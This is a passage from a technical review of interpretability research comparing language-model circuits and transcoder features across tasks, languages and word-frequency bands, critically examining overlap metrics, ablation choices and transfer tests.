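These figures also depend on circuit size. On average, the circuits ranged from 0.71% of a model's edges for agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects, so the overlap between those two could not exceed about 0.24. The overlap expected by chance for two circuits in this size range is between 0.004 and 0.015, so the median of 0.11 is at least seven times the chance level.

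The overlap between formal and functional tasks might arise because the functional prompts are also written in English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without ordinary language, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token. These tasks still overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average.

The edges common to every task mostly joined one MLP block to another, even though attention heads are far more numerous and most edges in the graph lead into heads. All of a model's MLP blocks appeared in every circuit, and the common edges ran through its whole depth. The researchers call this an "MLP backbone". It fits Li and Subramani's finding that component circuits for different tasks contain many of the same MLP blocks.

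They then excluded the backbone and compared the circuits again. Each circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Removing just the common edges could not have shrunk every circuit this much, because there can be no more common edges than edges in the smallest circuit, which is less than a quarter the size of the largest. The exclusion probably also removed other edges that touch MLP blocks. If so, the 0.10 mostly measures overlap in connections among heads.

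The same groups of related tasks appeared when the researchers compared nodes. The node circuits contained about a quarter of the model on average, so chance would give an overlap of about 0.14. An overlap of 0.11 would be unremarkable for nodes but is well above chance for edges. The clearest evidence for a division between formal and functional tasks came from transfer, which grouped the formal tasks together, rather than from either kind of overlap.

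### Two circuits for one task

Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is evidence of different mechanisms only if two circuits for the same task would overlap more. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that do the same task but share as few edges as possible.

They started from DiscoGP, a method that learns a score for every edge by gradient descent. Its training objective rewards circuits that do the task with few edges and whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing it. After finding one circuit, $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty,

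$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is the learned score of edge $e$, and $\sigma$ converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. The second search therefore pays a price for every edge it reuses. Edges outside a circuit contribute zero, so the circuit has to work without any activations from the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

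For IOI in GPT-2 small, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either one, an overlap of 4.1%, while their node overlap was 64.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, rather than in which components they contain.

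Density explains most of that contrast. The circuits contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes but only 3.56% and 3.97% of the edges. If they were selected independently and uniformly at random, circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 54% for nodes and 1.9% for edges. The table extends this calculation to three more of their tasks. The edge baselines for those tasks are approximate because they use the average density over 20 runs.

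| Task | Node overlap | Chance for nodes | Edge overlap | Chance for edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 64.2% | 54.1% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Grammatical contrasts from the BLiMP benchmark | 66.9% | 62.5% | 5.1% | about 1.2% |
| Agreement between determiner and noun ("these eyes") | 55.3% | 38.9% | 5.8% | about 0.7% |
| Completing Python documentation | 93.0% | 79.4% | 11.0% | about 1.6% |

For IOI, node overlap is 64% and edge overlap is 4%, a gap of 60 percentage points, but random sets of the same densities would produce a gap of 52. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the two mechanisms connect the same components differently. Relative to chance, the circuits are more similar in their edges than in their nodes. They share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, even though the search favored circuits that differ.

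Two ordinary extractions would also share more edges than the 4.1% found with the penalty. When Chen and colleagues dropped the penalty and changed only the random seed, the two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. Across nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 18.5% to 26.4%. Depending on the task, this is about 12 to 30 times the overlap between random circuits of the same average density, so the search does favour some edges over others. Still, repeat extractions overlap so little that, with this method, an edge overlap of 0.15 between two tasks would be close to the overlap between two extractions for the same task.

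### Whether the circuits share a core

Two circuits that share few edges might still depend on the same small essential core. Chen and colleagues looked for one by extracting 20 IOI circuits in succession with the penalty on reusing edges. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a core. But if circuits of this density were independent, we would expect fewer than one edge to be common to even three of them. The 11 edges common to all 20, despite the penalty, suggest that the circuits have something in common.

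Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search among them found a chain of three that still reached 86.7%. The chain runs from the input to MLP block 0, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Its first edge is the one missing from the unfaithful agreement circuit.

Removing the three-edge chain from the IOI circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded the chain found no circuit above 80%. However, these tests mixed the ABBA and BABA templates. Separate searches for each template found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three edges. An edge can therefore seem essential to a task because the task combines conditions that the model could handle separately.

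### Why alternatives might be common

Chen and colleagues argue that superposition makes such alternatives a general feature of language models. If edges contribute roughly linearly to the logits, a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. There are a huge number of ways to choose the edges, and different choices can add up to nearly the same effect.

They represent each circuit's effect as a point in a space with one dimension for each output on each prompt, then divide the space into small cells. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and have nearly the same effect. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one, so a cell that holds enough circuits must contain two with low overlap. The small difference between their effects does not change the model's answer if that answer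 leads by a wide enough margin.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats the effects of edges as linear near the intact model's behaviour, but the IOI circuits omit about 96% of the edges. It also has to assume that two circuits in the same cell stay close to the full model, because they could both disagree with it even though they agree with each other.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The upper bound on the number of cells at least doubles with every added dimension. If one output is measured on each of 156 prompts, the bound exceeds the number of circuits, so counting alone no longer guarantees a match. Real edges may have much more similar effects than in this worst case, but that would need to be tested.

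### Whether the intact model uses both circuits

The experiments show that GPT-2 small contains very different subgraphs that can produce the right name. Chen and colleagues go further and claim that these alternatives are already active when the model runs normally. They distinguish these alternatives from backup heads, which take over only after researchers ablate the main heads.

Their method gives limited support for this claim because it sets all other edges to zero. A component in the intact model almost never receives zeros from everything outside a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier advice against zero ablation, which can push activations outside their normal range and break the model even when the ablated parts are unimportant. A search under zero ablation could also select edges because they work well in this unusual state. The overlap penalty adds to this concern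 because it steers the search away from edges in the first circuit, including any that the intact model relies on most.

The choice of ablation affects how consistently ACDC finds the same edges. Chen and colleagues ran it on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When ACDC replaced edges with activations from corrupted prompts, 174 of 608 edges (29%) appeared in every run, compared with 302 of 6,951 (4%) when it replaced them with zeros at the same threshold.

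How much circuits overlap also depends on the training objective. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When they trained it only to choose between the two names in the IOI task, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.064. When they trained it to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.34. They suggest that the stricter objective retains edges that have little to do with the task. Another possible explanation is that many subgraphs may choose the right name, and the stricter objective rules out those that otherwise behave differently from the model.

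The two IOI circuits don't behave like independent mechanisms either. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it fails when the model's other edges are active. In both cases, the model doesn't have two complete circuits that can each take over from the other.

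A better test would leave the rest of the model running on clean inputs and corrupt only the edges unique to one circuit. If doing this to each circuit in turn lowered the correct name's logit both times, the intact model would be using both circuits. The test would need to measure the logit because accuracy might not change if the other circuit were enough to produce the correct name.

### Edges at particular token positions

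Each edge in these comparisons pools all token positions. If a head reads from MLP block 0 at "keys" in one condition and at "cabinet" in another, the pooled graph contains the same edge in both conditions. A graph with a separate copy of each component at each position would contain a different edge in each condition.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identified two ways that pooling scores across positions can distort a circuit. An edge that strongly helps at one position and strongly hurts at another can have a total score near zero, so the search misses it. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

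They measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges with different ways of combining scores. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. Summing absolute scores across positions, rather than taking the largest, changed 17.5%. When they kept the method fixed and used different subsets of the data, less than 4% changed. How scores are combined across positions can therefore change which edges are in a circuit before it is compared with another.

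Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which record whether a head at one position depends on the query, key or value from a particular position. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits had far fewer edges than pooled circuits and were about as faithful. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a pooled circuit has to include each of its edges at every position.

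Comparing circuits by position requires a rule for matching positions across prompts, because the third token may be the subject in one sentence and a preposition in another. Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans. In sentences about how long something lasted, "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, although "Black Plague" has more tokens. The researchers add up the edge scores within each span, then build the circuit from connections between spans.

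Researchers could also use a schema to compare two conditions, such as English and Spanish agreement, by matching subject with subject and the position before the verb with the same position in the other language. But the schemas require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. This works for "The keys on the cabinet" and "Las llaves del armario", but not for comparing English with a language that puts the verb before its subject. In the ABBA and BABA templates, matching the names by order pairs the correct name in one template with the repeated name in the other, while matching them by role puts the spans in a different order in each template. The same two circuits could therefore have different edge overlaps under the two matching rules.

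## When different edges do the same work

Even repeat extractions for a single task can share few edges, so low edge overlap alone can't show that a model handles two conditions differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in a prompt are, which shouldn't change how a model does the task, and tested whether the resulting circuits could replace one another.

### Copying common and rare words

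Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, because it followed those five words the first time. The rule is the same for common and rare words.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Each band covers roughly a 3.5-fold range of frequency, and the researchers matched the bands for word length. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one band. The fifth condition, the control, draws from all four bands and picks common words more often.

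The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The corrupted prompts replaced the repeated five words with other words from the same band, which removed the cue for copying. Each condition used three fresh sets of prompts, for a total of 75 circuits. For each model, the researchers chose a pruning threshold on the control condition and used it for every band, so the threshold can't explain differences between bands.

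The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M does so only 30.1% of the time in the rarest band and 67.0% in the most common, so its results are harder to interpret. The circuits matter to the task. When the researchers removed a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to one correct prompt in 225 for the other six.

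In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands have an average edge overlap of 0.366, while circuits from two sets of prompts in the same band overlap by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't by itself show that the model copies common and rare words differently. The gap between these two kinds of overlap is 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models and is statistically reliable in each, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but far less than drawing new prompts from the same band does.

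The researchers call the edges selected under all five conditions the universal core. It makes up 73.7% of the average circuit in Pythia-70M but only 27.2% in Pythia-1.4B. The core includes many of the heads one would expect to do the copying. In Pythia-1B, for example, it includes every head the researchers classified as an induction head.

Band-specific edges, at the other extreme, are selected in only one condition. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57–82% of core edges. If an edge did something that only rare words require, it should keep appearing in repeated extractions on rare words.

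### Adding edges to the core

To test what the remaining edges do, the researchers added them to the core and measured the gain in accuracy. Let $U$ be the core, $S_b$ the edges added from condition $b$, and $D_c$ the test prompts for condition $c$. The gain is

$$\Delta_{b\to c}=\text{Acc}(U\cup S_b,D_c)-\text{Acc}(U,D_c).$$

Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other four conditions divided by the gain on the condition that supplied the edges:

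$$\text{TE}(b)=\frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{c\neq b}\Delta_{b\to c}}{\Delta_{b\to b}}.$$

A value of 1 means the added edges help other conditions as much as their own, while a value near 0 means they help only their own.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81.4% |
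| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97.0% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the gains depend on which edges are added. Transfer efficiency, the ratio of the two gains, rises from 81.4% to 97.0%, but this does not mean that the edges become more general in larger models. The difference between the two gains is 0.023 in both the smallest and the largest model. The ratio is higher in Pythia-1.4B because its core performs poorly alone, which leaves more room for any added edges to improve accuracy.

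It is also unclear which edges produce the gain. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as band-specific. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the accuracy gap between the core and the complete circuit to two decimal places. They also report that band-specific edges add almost nothing beyond what more widely shared edges provide. The added set may have included every edge outside the core, including many that several conditions share. Transfer efficiency would then measure how well complete circuits transfer and would provide little evidence about band-specific edges. Alternatively, band-specific edges may be able to replace the shared ones, but it would be surprising if they closed the gap so exactly in all five models.

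Another test avoids this ambiguity by keeping only the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges recovered at least 99% of the gap between the core and the complete circuit. These models therefore barely need edges specific to one band to do the task in any band.

Circuits still do slightly better on their own condition, by 0.016 to 0.029. The researchers attribute this to the way they corrupted the excluded edges, because the advantage disappears when they set those edges to zero instead (zero ablation). But the three largest models barely work under zero ablation, with gains of at most 0.004, so they had little chance of showing an advantage. With average activations instead of zeros, the advantage in these three models was larger, at 0.048 to 0.069, but not statistically significant. These results are better evidence that any advantage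 is small than that there is none.

The pattern was similar for subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across three bands matched for word length. Only Pythia-410M showed a reliable advantage (0.019) for a circuit's own band.

The researchers also swapped residual-stream activations between copying prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, so they may show that the bands share a way of representing the answer rather than a way of finding it.

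In the intact models, however, predictions settle later for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% of the way through for common ones. The extracted circuits show nearly the same delay. Two conditions can therefore differ in how the computation unfolds even when their circuits are largely interchangeable.

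### Testing components or testing edges

The unit of analysis also matters when researchers test a circuit. ACDC selects edges, but a test can preserve either those edges alone or all the output of the selected components.

- Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges clean and corrupts all the others.
- Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a component clean if the component is the source of at least one selected edge.

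In a graph with three nodes, an early head A sends its result to a later head B and to the output O, and B sends its result to O. If 70% of the effect on the answer goes directly from A to O and 30% goes through B, a circuit made of A→B and B→O scores 0.3 at edge level, because the test corrupts A→O. The same circuit scores 1 at source level, because A is the source of a selected edge, so A→O stays clean.

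A second circuit, made of A→O and B→O, shares one of three edges with the first. It scores 0.7 at edge level because B receives nothing useful from A. At source level, it again scores 1. Any two circuits with the same source components get the same source-level score because the test keeps the same edges clean for both.

In the Pythia models, source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest increase in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%. The core is incomplete by design, so these figures show how much source-level evaluation can hide missing edges. It must inflate the accuracy of complete circuits less, since those in Pythia-1.4B already average 88% at edge level.

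Source-level evaluation also hides the fact that many sets of edges can produce the same behaviour. It expands circuits with the same sources but different edges into the same larger graph. If that graph works, it may be because of edges that ACDC had discarded. Suppose a researcher extracts one circuit for common words and another for rare words, and the two have different edges but both succeed at source level. The researcher still wouldn't know whether either set of selected edges could replace the other.

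*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the measured faithfulness of an IOI circuit changes when the test ablates edges instead of nodes. When the test also restricted edges to particular token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did. This could happen if the excluded edges normally weaken this preference.

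### A task with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference in mechanism between the frequency bands would mean little if the tests could not detect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt signals which one applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the query in a fixed table memorised during training.

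They trained ten small four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. They then checked, without extracting any circuits, that the rules used different components. In six of the seven models, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

In these six models, the same extraction method and tests detected the difference. Circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so the edges added for one rule did not help with the other.

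This control is an easy case because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The researchers also excluded the model that failed the separation check. The result shows that the tests can detect a large difference in a small model, but two mechanisms that use the same heads in different ways might be much harder to tell apart.

The tests on frequency bands have other limits.

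- They had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily miss anything smaller.
- The circuits pool token positions, so a transferred circuit could succeed even if two bands used its edges at different positions. An attribution check found that bands differ slightly but reliably in where shared edges matter, but the researchers did not run transfer tests with separate edges for each position.
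- None of the circuits consist of features. An edge could carry different information about rare and common words, and the edge lists would not record this.

### Redundant routes and backup heads

Redundancy could explain how one computation yields many circuits. Suppose edges p and q carry the same signal, so the model needs only one of them, and ACDC tests p first. If removing p changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, ACDC deletes p and then has to keep q. If the change is slightly above the threshold on a different set of prompts, ACDC keeps p and can then delete q. The two circuits differ, even though the model processes both sets of prompts in the same way.

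The band-specific edges seem to result from such close decisions. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with EAP-IG and took as many top edges as the ACDC circuit contained. Between 59% and 84% of the band-specific edges fell outside this set, compared with 20–32% of the core edges. ACDC's selections therefore tend to vary among the edges that EAP-IG ranks lower.

The results fit a model with some indispensable edges and others that can substitute for one another, rather than an intact model that runs several complete circuits side by side. Removing one circuit left the model unable to do the task, as with the IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues.

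Backup pathways are a different kind of redundancy, because they become more active after damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation for single heads. In tests on a million tokens of ordinary training text, the rest of Pythia-1B partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The effect also appeared in models of other sizes and families, but it was rarely complete.

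Backup pathways can mislead a comparison. If a head has a good backup in English but not in Spanish, ablating it will reduce performance more in Spanish, even if the intact model uses the head equally in both languages. And if a researcher ablates a head and then searches for a circuit, the search may find a backup that contributes little in normal operation.

Some behaviours may have no compact backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by removing a circuit from the graph and running EAP-IG again on what was left. In all four models, the best replacement circuits had faithfulness near zero. The same happened after removing only a small part of the circuit that earlier tests had identified as necessary. This is evidence against an independent second circuit, but not against interchangeable edges around a common core, because any alternative that needs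 one of the removed core edges would also fail.

### Text and images

Low overlap between two circuits can also hide the fact that they really differ in one part but have interchangeable mechanisms in another. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studied three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text and have 7 to 12 billion parameters. It compared how the models answer the same question about a picture and about text. In one of the five tasks, the model counts objects in either a picture or a list of words.

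Their circuits consist of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at particular token positions, so the comparison concerns nodes rather than edges. They divided each circuit into three parts. The data part processes the picture or the text that describes it, the query part processes the question, and the generation part works at the last token, where the model produces its answer. To allow for chance, they normalised the overlap as

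$$\frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{1-J_{\text{random}}},$$

where $J_{\text{random}}$ is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes.

The normalised overlap between text and image circuits was close to zero for the data parts. It averaged 12% for the query parts and 38% for the generation parts. Judging by overlap alone, the model seems to use largely different mechanisms at every stage, with some sharing at the end.

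The researchers then replaced one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit, and vice versa, and measured faithfulness on the original task. They scaled the results so that swapping in random components set the bottom of the scale and the unaltered circuit set the top. Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect, but swapping the data parts lowered faithfulness to the level of random components.

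The query parts therefore do similar work with mostly different components, while the data parts do different work. A mismatch in positions probably doesn't explain why the data swap failed. Positions in a picture don't naturally correspond to positions in a sentence, so the researchers kept each swapped component active at all data positions, which should make the swap more likely to succeed.

Another experiment supports the conclusion that the data parts matter. The models' representations of pictures come to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, after much of the information has already moved to the question. Nikankin and colleagues took activations at the picture positions from later layers and inserted them into earlier ones. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text. The same intervention on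 text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases. The researchers used whichever layers worked best, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, but overlap scores alone would not have shown where to intervene.

### What successful transfer leaves open

Transfer shows that a circuit's parts are sufficient for another condition, but it doesn't show that the two conditions' circuits are equivalent. A larger circuit can transfer simply because it contains the smaller one. The Hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small transferred broadly partly because it was large.

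Circuit size also seems to matter in the copying experiments. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest band contain 3.2% of the model's edges on average, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, slightly above the 90.7% average of those bands' own circuits. Circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer bands, whose own circuits averaged 82.9%. Transfer efficiency averages over both directions, which obscures this 11-point shortfall.

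However, the larger circuits do not fully contain the smaller ones. At the average overlap of 0.366, a circuit for the rarest band and one for the most common band would share about 1,230 edges, or roughly 61% of the smaller circuit. The rest of the advantage may come from extra edges that provide other routes to the answer. For subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models. This fits the explanation that circuit size, rather than word frequency itself, causes the asymmetry.

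A fairer test would match the sizes of the two circuits and report transfer in each direction. Failure in both directions would be much harder to explain by containment. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such failures between variants of one task. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to track which entities belong together. The circuit for one variant was 93% faithful on its own prompts, but a circuit from another variant was only 39% faithful on them. The two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.46, higher than the average of 0.366 between frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B, where most of the accuracy transferred. The scores come from different models and methods, but moderate overlap seems a poor guide to transfer here, as it was in GPT-2 small.

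## Comparing features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

When features are the unit of analysis, two mechanisms count as the same if the model represents the same variables in both conditions and those variables affect one another in the same way. In the agreement example, a "plural subject" feature would have to be active after both "The keys on the cabinet" and "Las llaves del armario" and promote plural verb forms in both languages. The heads or neurons that carry the information to the verb could differ.

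Comparing features can therefore reveal sharing that comparing heads, neurons or edges would miss. But those units are parts of the model, while features come from an auxiliary network that a researcher trains. Using a different auxiliary network can change the verdict even though the model stays the same.

### How a feature-level comparison works

A researcher runs prompts with the same meaning in two languages, lists the features from one dictionary that are active on each prompt, and computes the overlap at each layer. A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so a stricter comparison keeps only the features with large estimated effects on the output.

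To compare interactions as well, researchers can build an attribution graph for each prompt. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues developed, the nodes are the active transcoder features at each token position, the token embeddings, the likely outputs, and error nodes. An error node stands for the part of an MLP block's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The total input to a feature $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges,

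$$h_t=\sum_s a_s w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of the linear paths from $s$ to $t$ on that prompt.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The result depends heavily on the pruning threshold. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues obtained graphs with 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes at four thresholds. A feature can therefore be active in both languages but remain in only one language's graph after pruning.

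### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found circuits they describe as very similar. In each language, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while other features track the language of the prompt and select the language of the answer.

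The individual features match less well than this description suggests. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts (a three-way overlap of 0.74), but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs (0.37). Both figures leave out features in language-specific groups, so the overlap between the complete graphs is probably lower.

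Interventions give better evidence for a shared mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues treated the computation's operation (antonym), operand (small) and output language as variables and changed each one separately.

- They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again taken from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
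- They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The synonym experiment required raising the features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, well outside the normal range. But the output switched at about four times the synonym-prompt level in every language, as one would expect if the three circuits used these features in the same way.

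The circuits differ somewhat at the output. The multilingual features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words, while the French and Chinese circuits rely more on features that produce a word in a particular language. The model seems to share the main variables across languages but connect them to the answer somewhat differently.

### Overlap across whole paragraphs

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the sharing extends beyond simple prompts. They collected paragraphs on many topics, with translations into French and Chinese, and listed the features active anywhere in each paragraph. For every layer and pair of languages, they compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more often shared across languages.

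Claude 3.5 Haiku had more feature overlap between translations than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as greater generalisation in the more capable model. However, each model needs its own dictionary, and dictionaries differ in quality. In the companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues, the largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token. For an 18-layer research model, presumably the smaller model in this comparison, the figures were 11.5% and 88. Comparing each model with its own baseline of unrelated paragraphs helps, but the dictionaries may still contribute to the difference.

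Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to these measurements and found that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. This may be because longer texts activate more irrelevant features in both languages, or because the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs with each other, and then the last sentences. The last sentences tended to overlap more, although they aren't longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. Both results favour the second explanation, although Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary. An overlap score from a six-word prompt therefore can't be compared directly with one from a paragraph.

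Unrelated paragraphs provide a floor for the score, but a ceiling would require paraphrases in the same language.

### The same feature in other languages and tasks

Grammatical features also recur across languages, as Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. When they ablated only the multilingual features, classifier performance fell to near chance across languages. This suggests that the information the classifiers needed was mostly in shared features, but a classifier can use information that the model itself ignores. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also used the features to change the model's output in a translation task, which is better evidence that the model depends on them.

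One feature can also serve different tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active on "36+59", in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9, gives a publication year ending in 5. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Arithmetic problems and citations therefore share this step, although the model needs other features to detect that a citation requires addition.

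The same feature can have different effects in different problems, depending on how it interacts with other features. In a plain addition problem, features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9. In "(4 + 5) * 3", they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and other features make the model more likely to use 9 this way.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report little sharing of features between two tasks. They studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". They identified features that influence which continuation the model prefers, then asked the model follow-up questions about such sentences. The model did not reuse those features to answer.

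Their circuits illustrate two problems with comparing lists of features. Most active features corresponded to one reading of the sentence, but some corresponded to the other. Like Gidi and colleagues' absolute scores for heads, a list without signs would also count a feature as a match even if it had opposite effects on two prompts.

The feature lists may also be incomplete. In Pythia-70M, the circuits for two kinds of garden-path sentence had 155 and 65 features and faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48, both far from 1. Hanna and Mueller say that a score near 1 would take many hundreds of features, far more than they could label by hand. Measuring the overlap between such circuits would compare only the most influential parts of each mechanism.

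### Five languages in different proportions

Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features might depend on a large amount of English in its training data, which are not public. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of English. They trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. A fifth model saw no English. They trained the tokenizer and the transcoders on balanced data, so neither should have a built-in bias towards English.

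Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activity is spread across the languages. Let $p_l(f)$ be the fraction of the text sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. The score is the entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f).$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The researchers averaged these scores within each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

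The average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern appeared in all four mixtures and in the model without English, whose average peaked in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage therefore does not require a dominant language, or English in particular. The pattern was absent in 4-layer models trained on children's stories, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain size for the pattern to emerge, but the smaller models also differed in training text, so the experiment does not isolate depth as the cause.

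High entropy doesn't guarantee that a feature means the same thing in each language, because a feature that responds to unrelated words in five languages would also score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues found something similar in the earliest layers, where some features that mostly respond to one token also respond to unrelated ones. They therefore based their main results on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly, which lowers the scores.

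The cutoff for calling a feature language-specific matters too. In a separate analysis, the researchers called a frequently active feature language-specific if at least half of the sequences activating it were in one language. A feature with 50% of its active sequences in English and 12.5% in each of the four other languages would count as English-specific, yet its entropy score would be 0.86.

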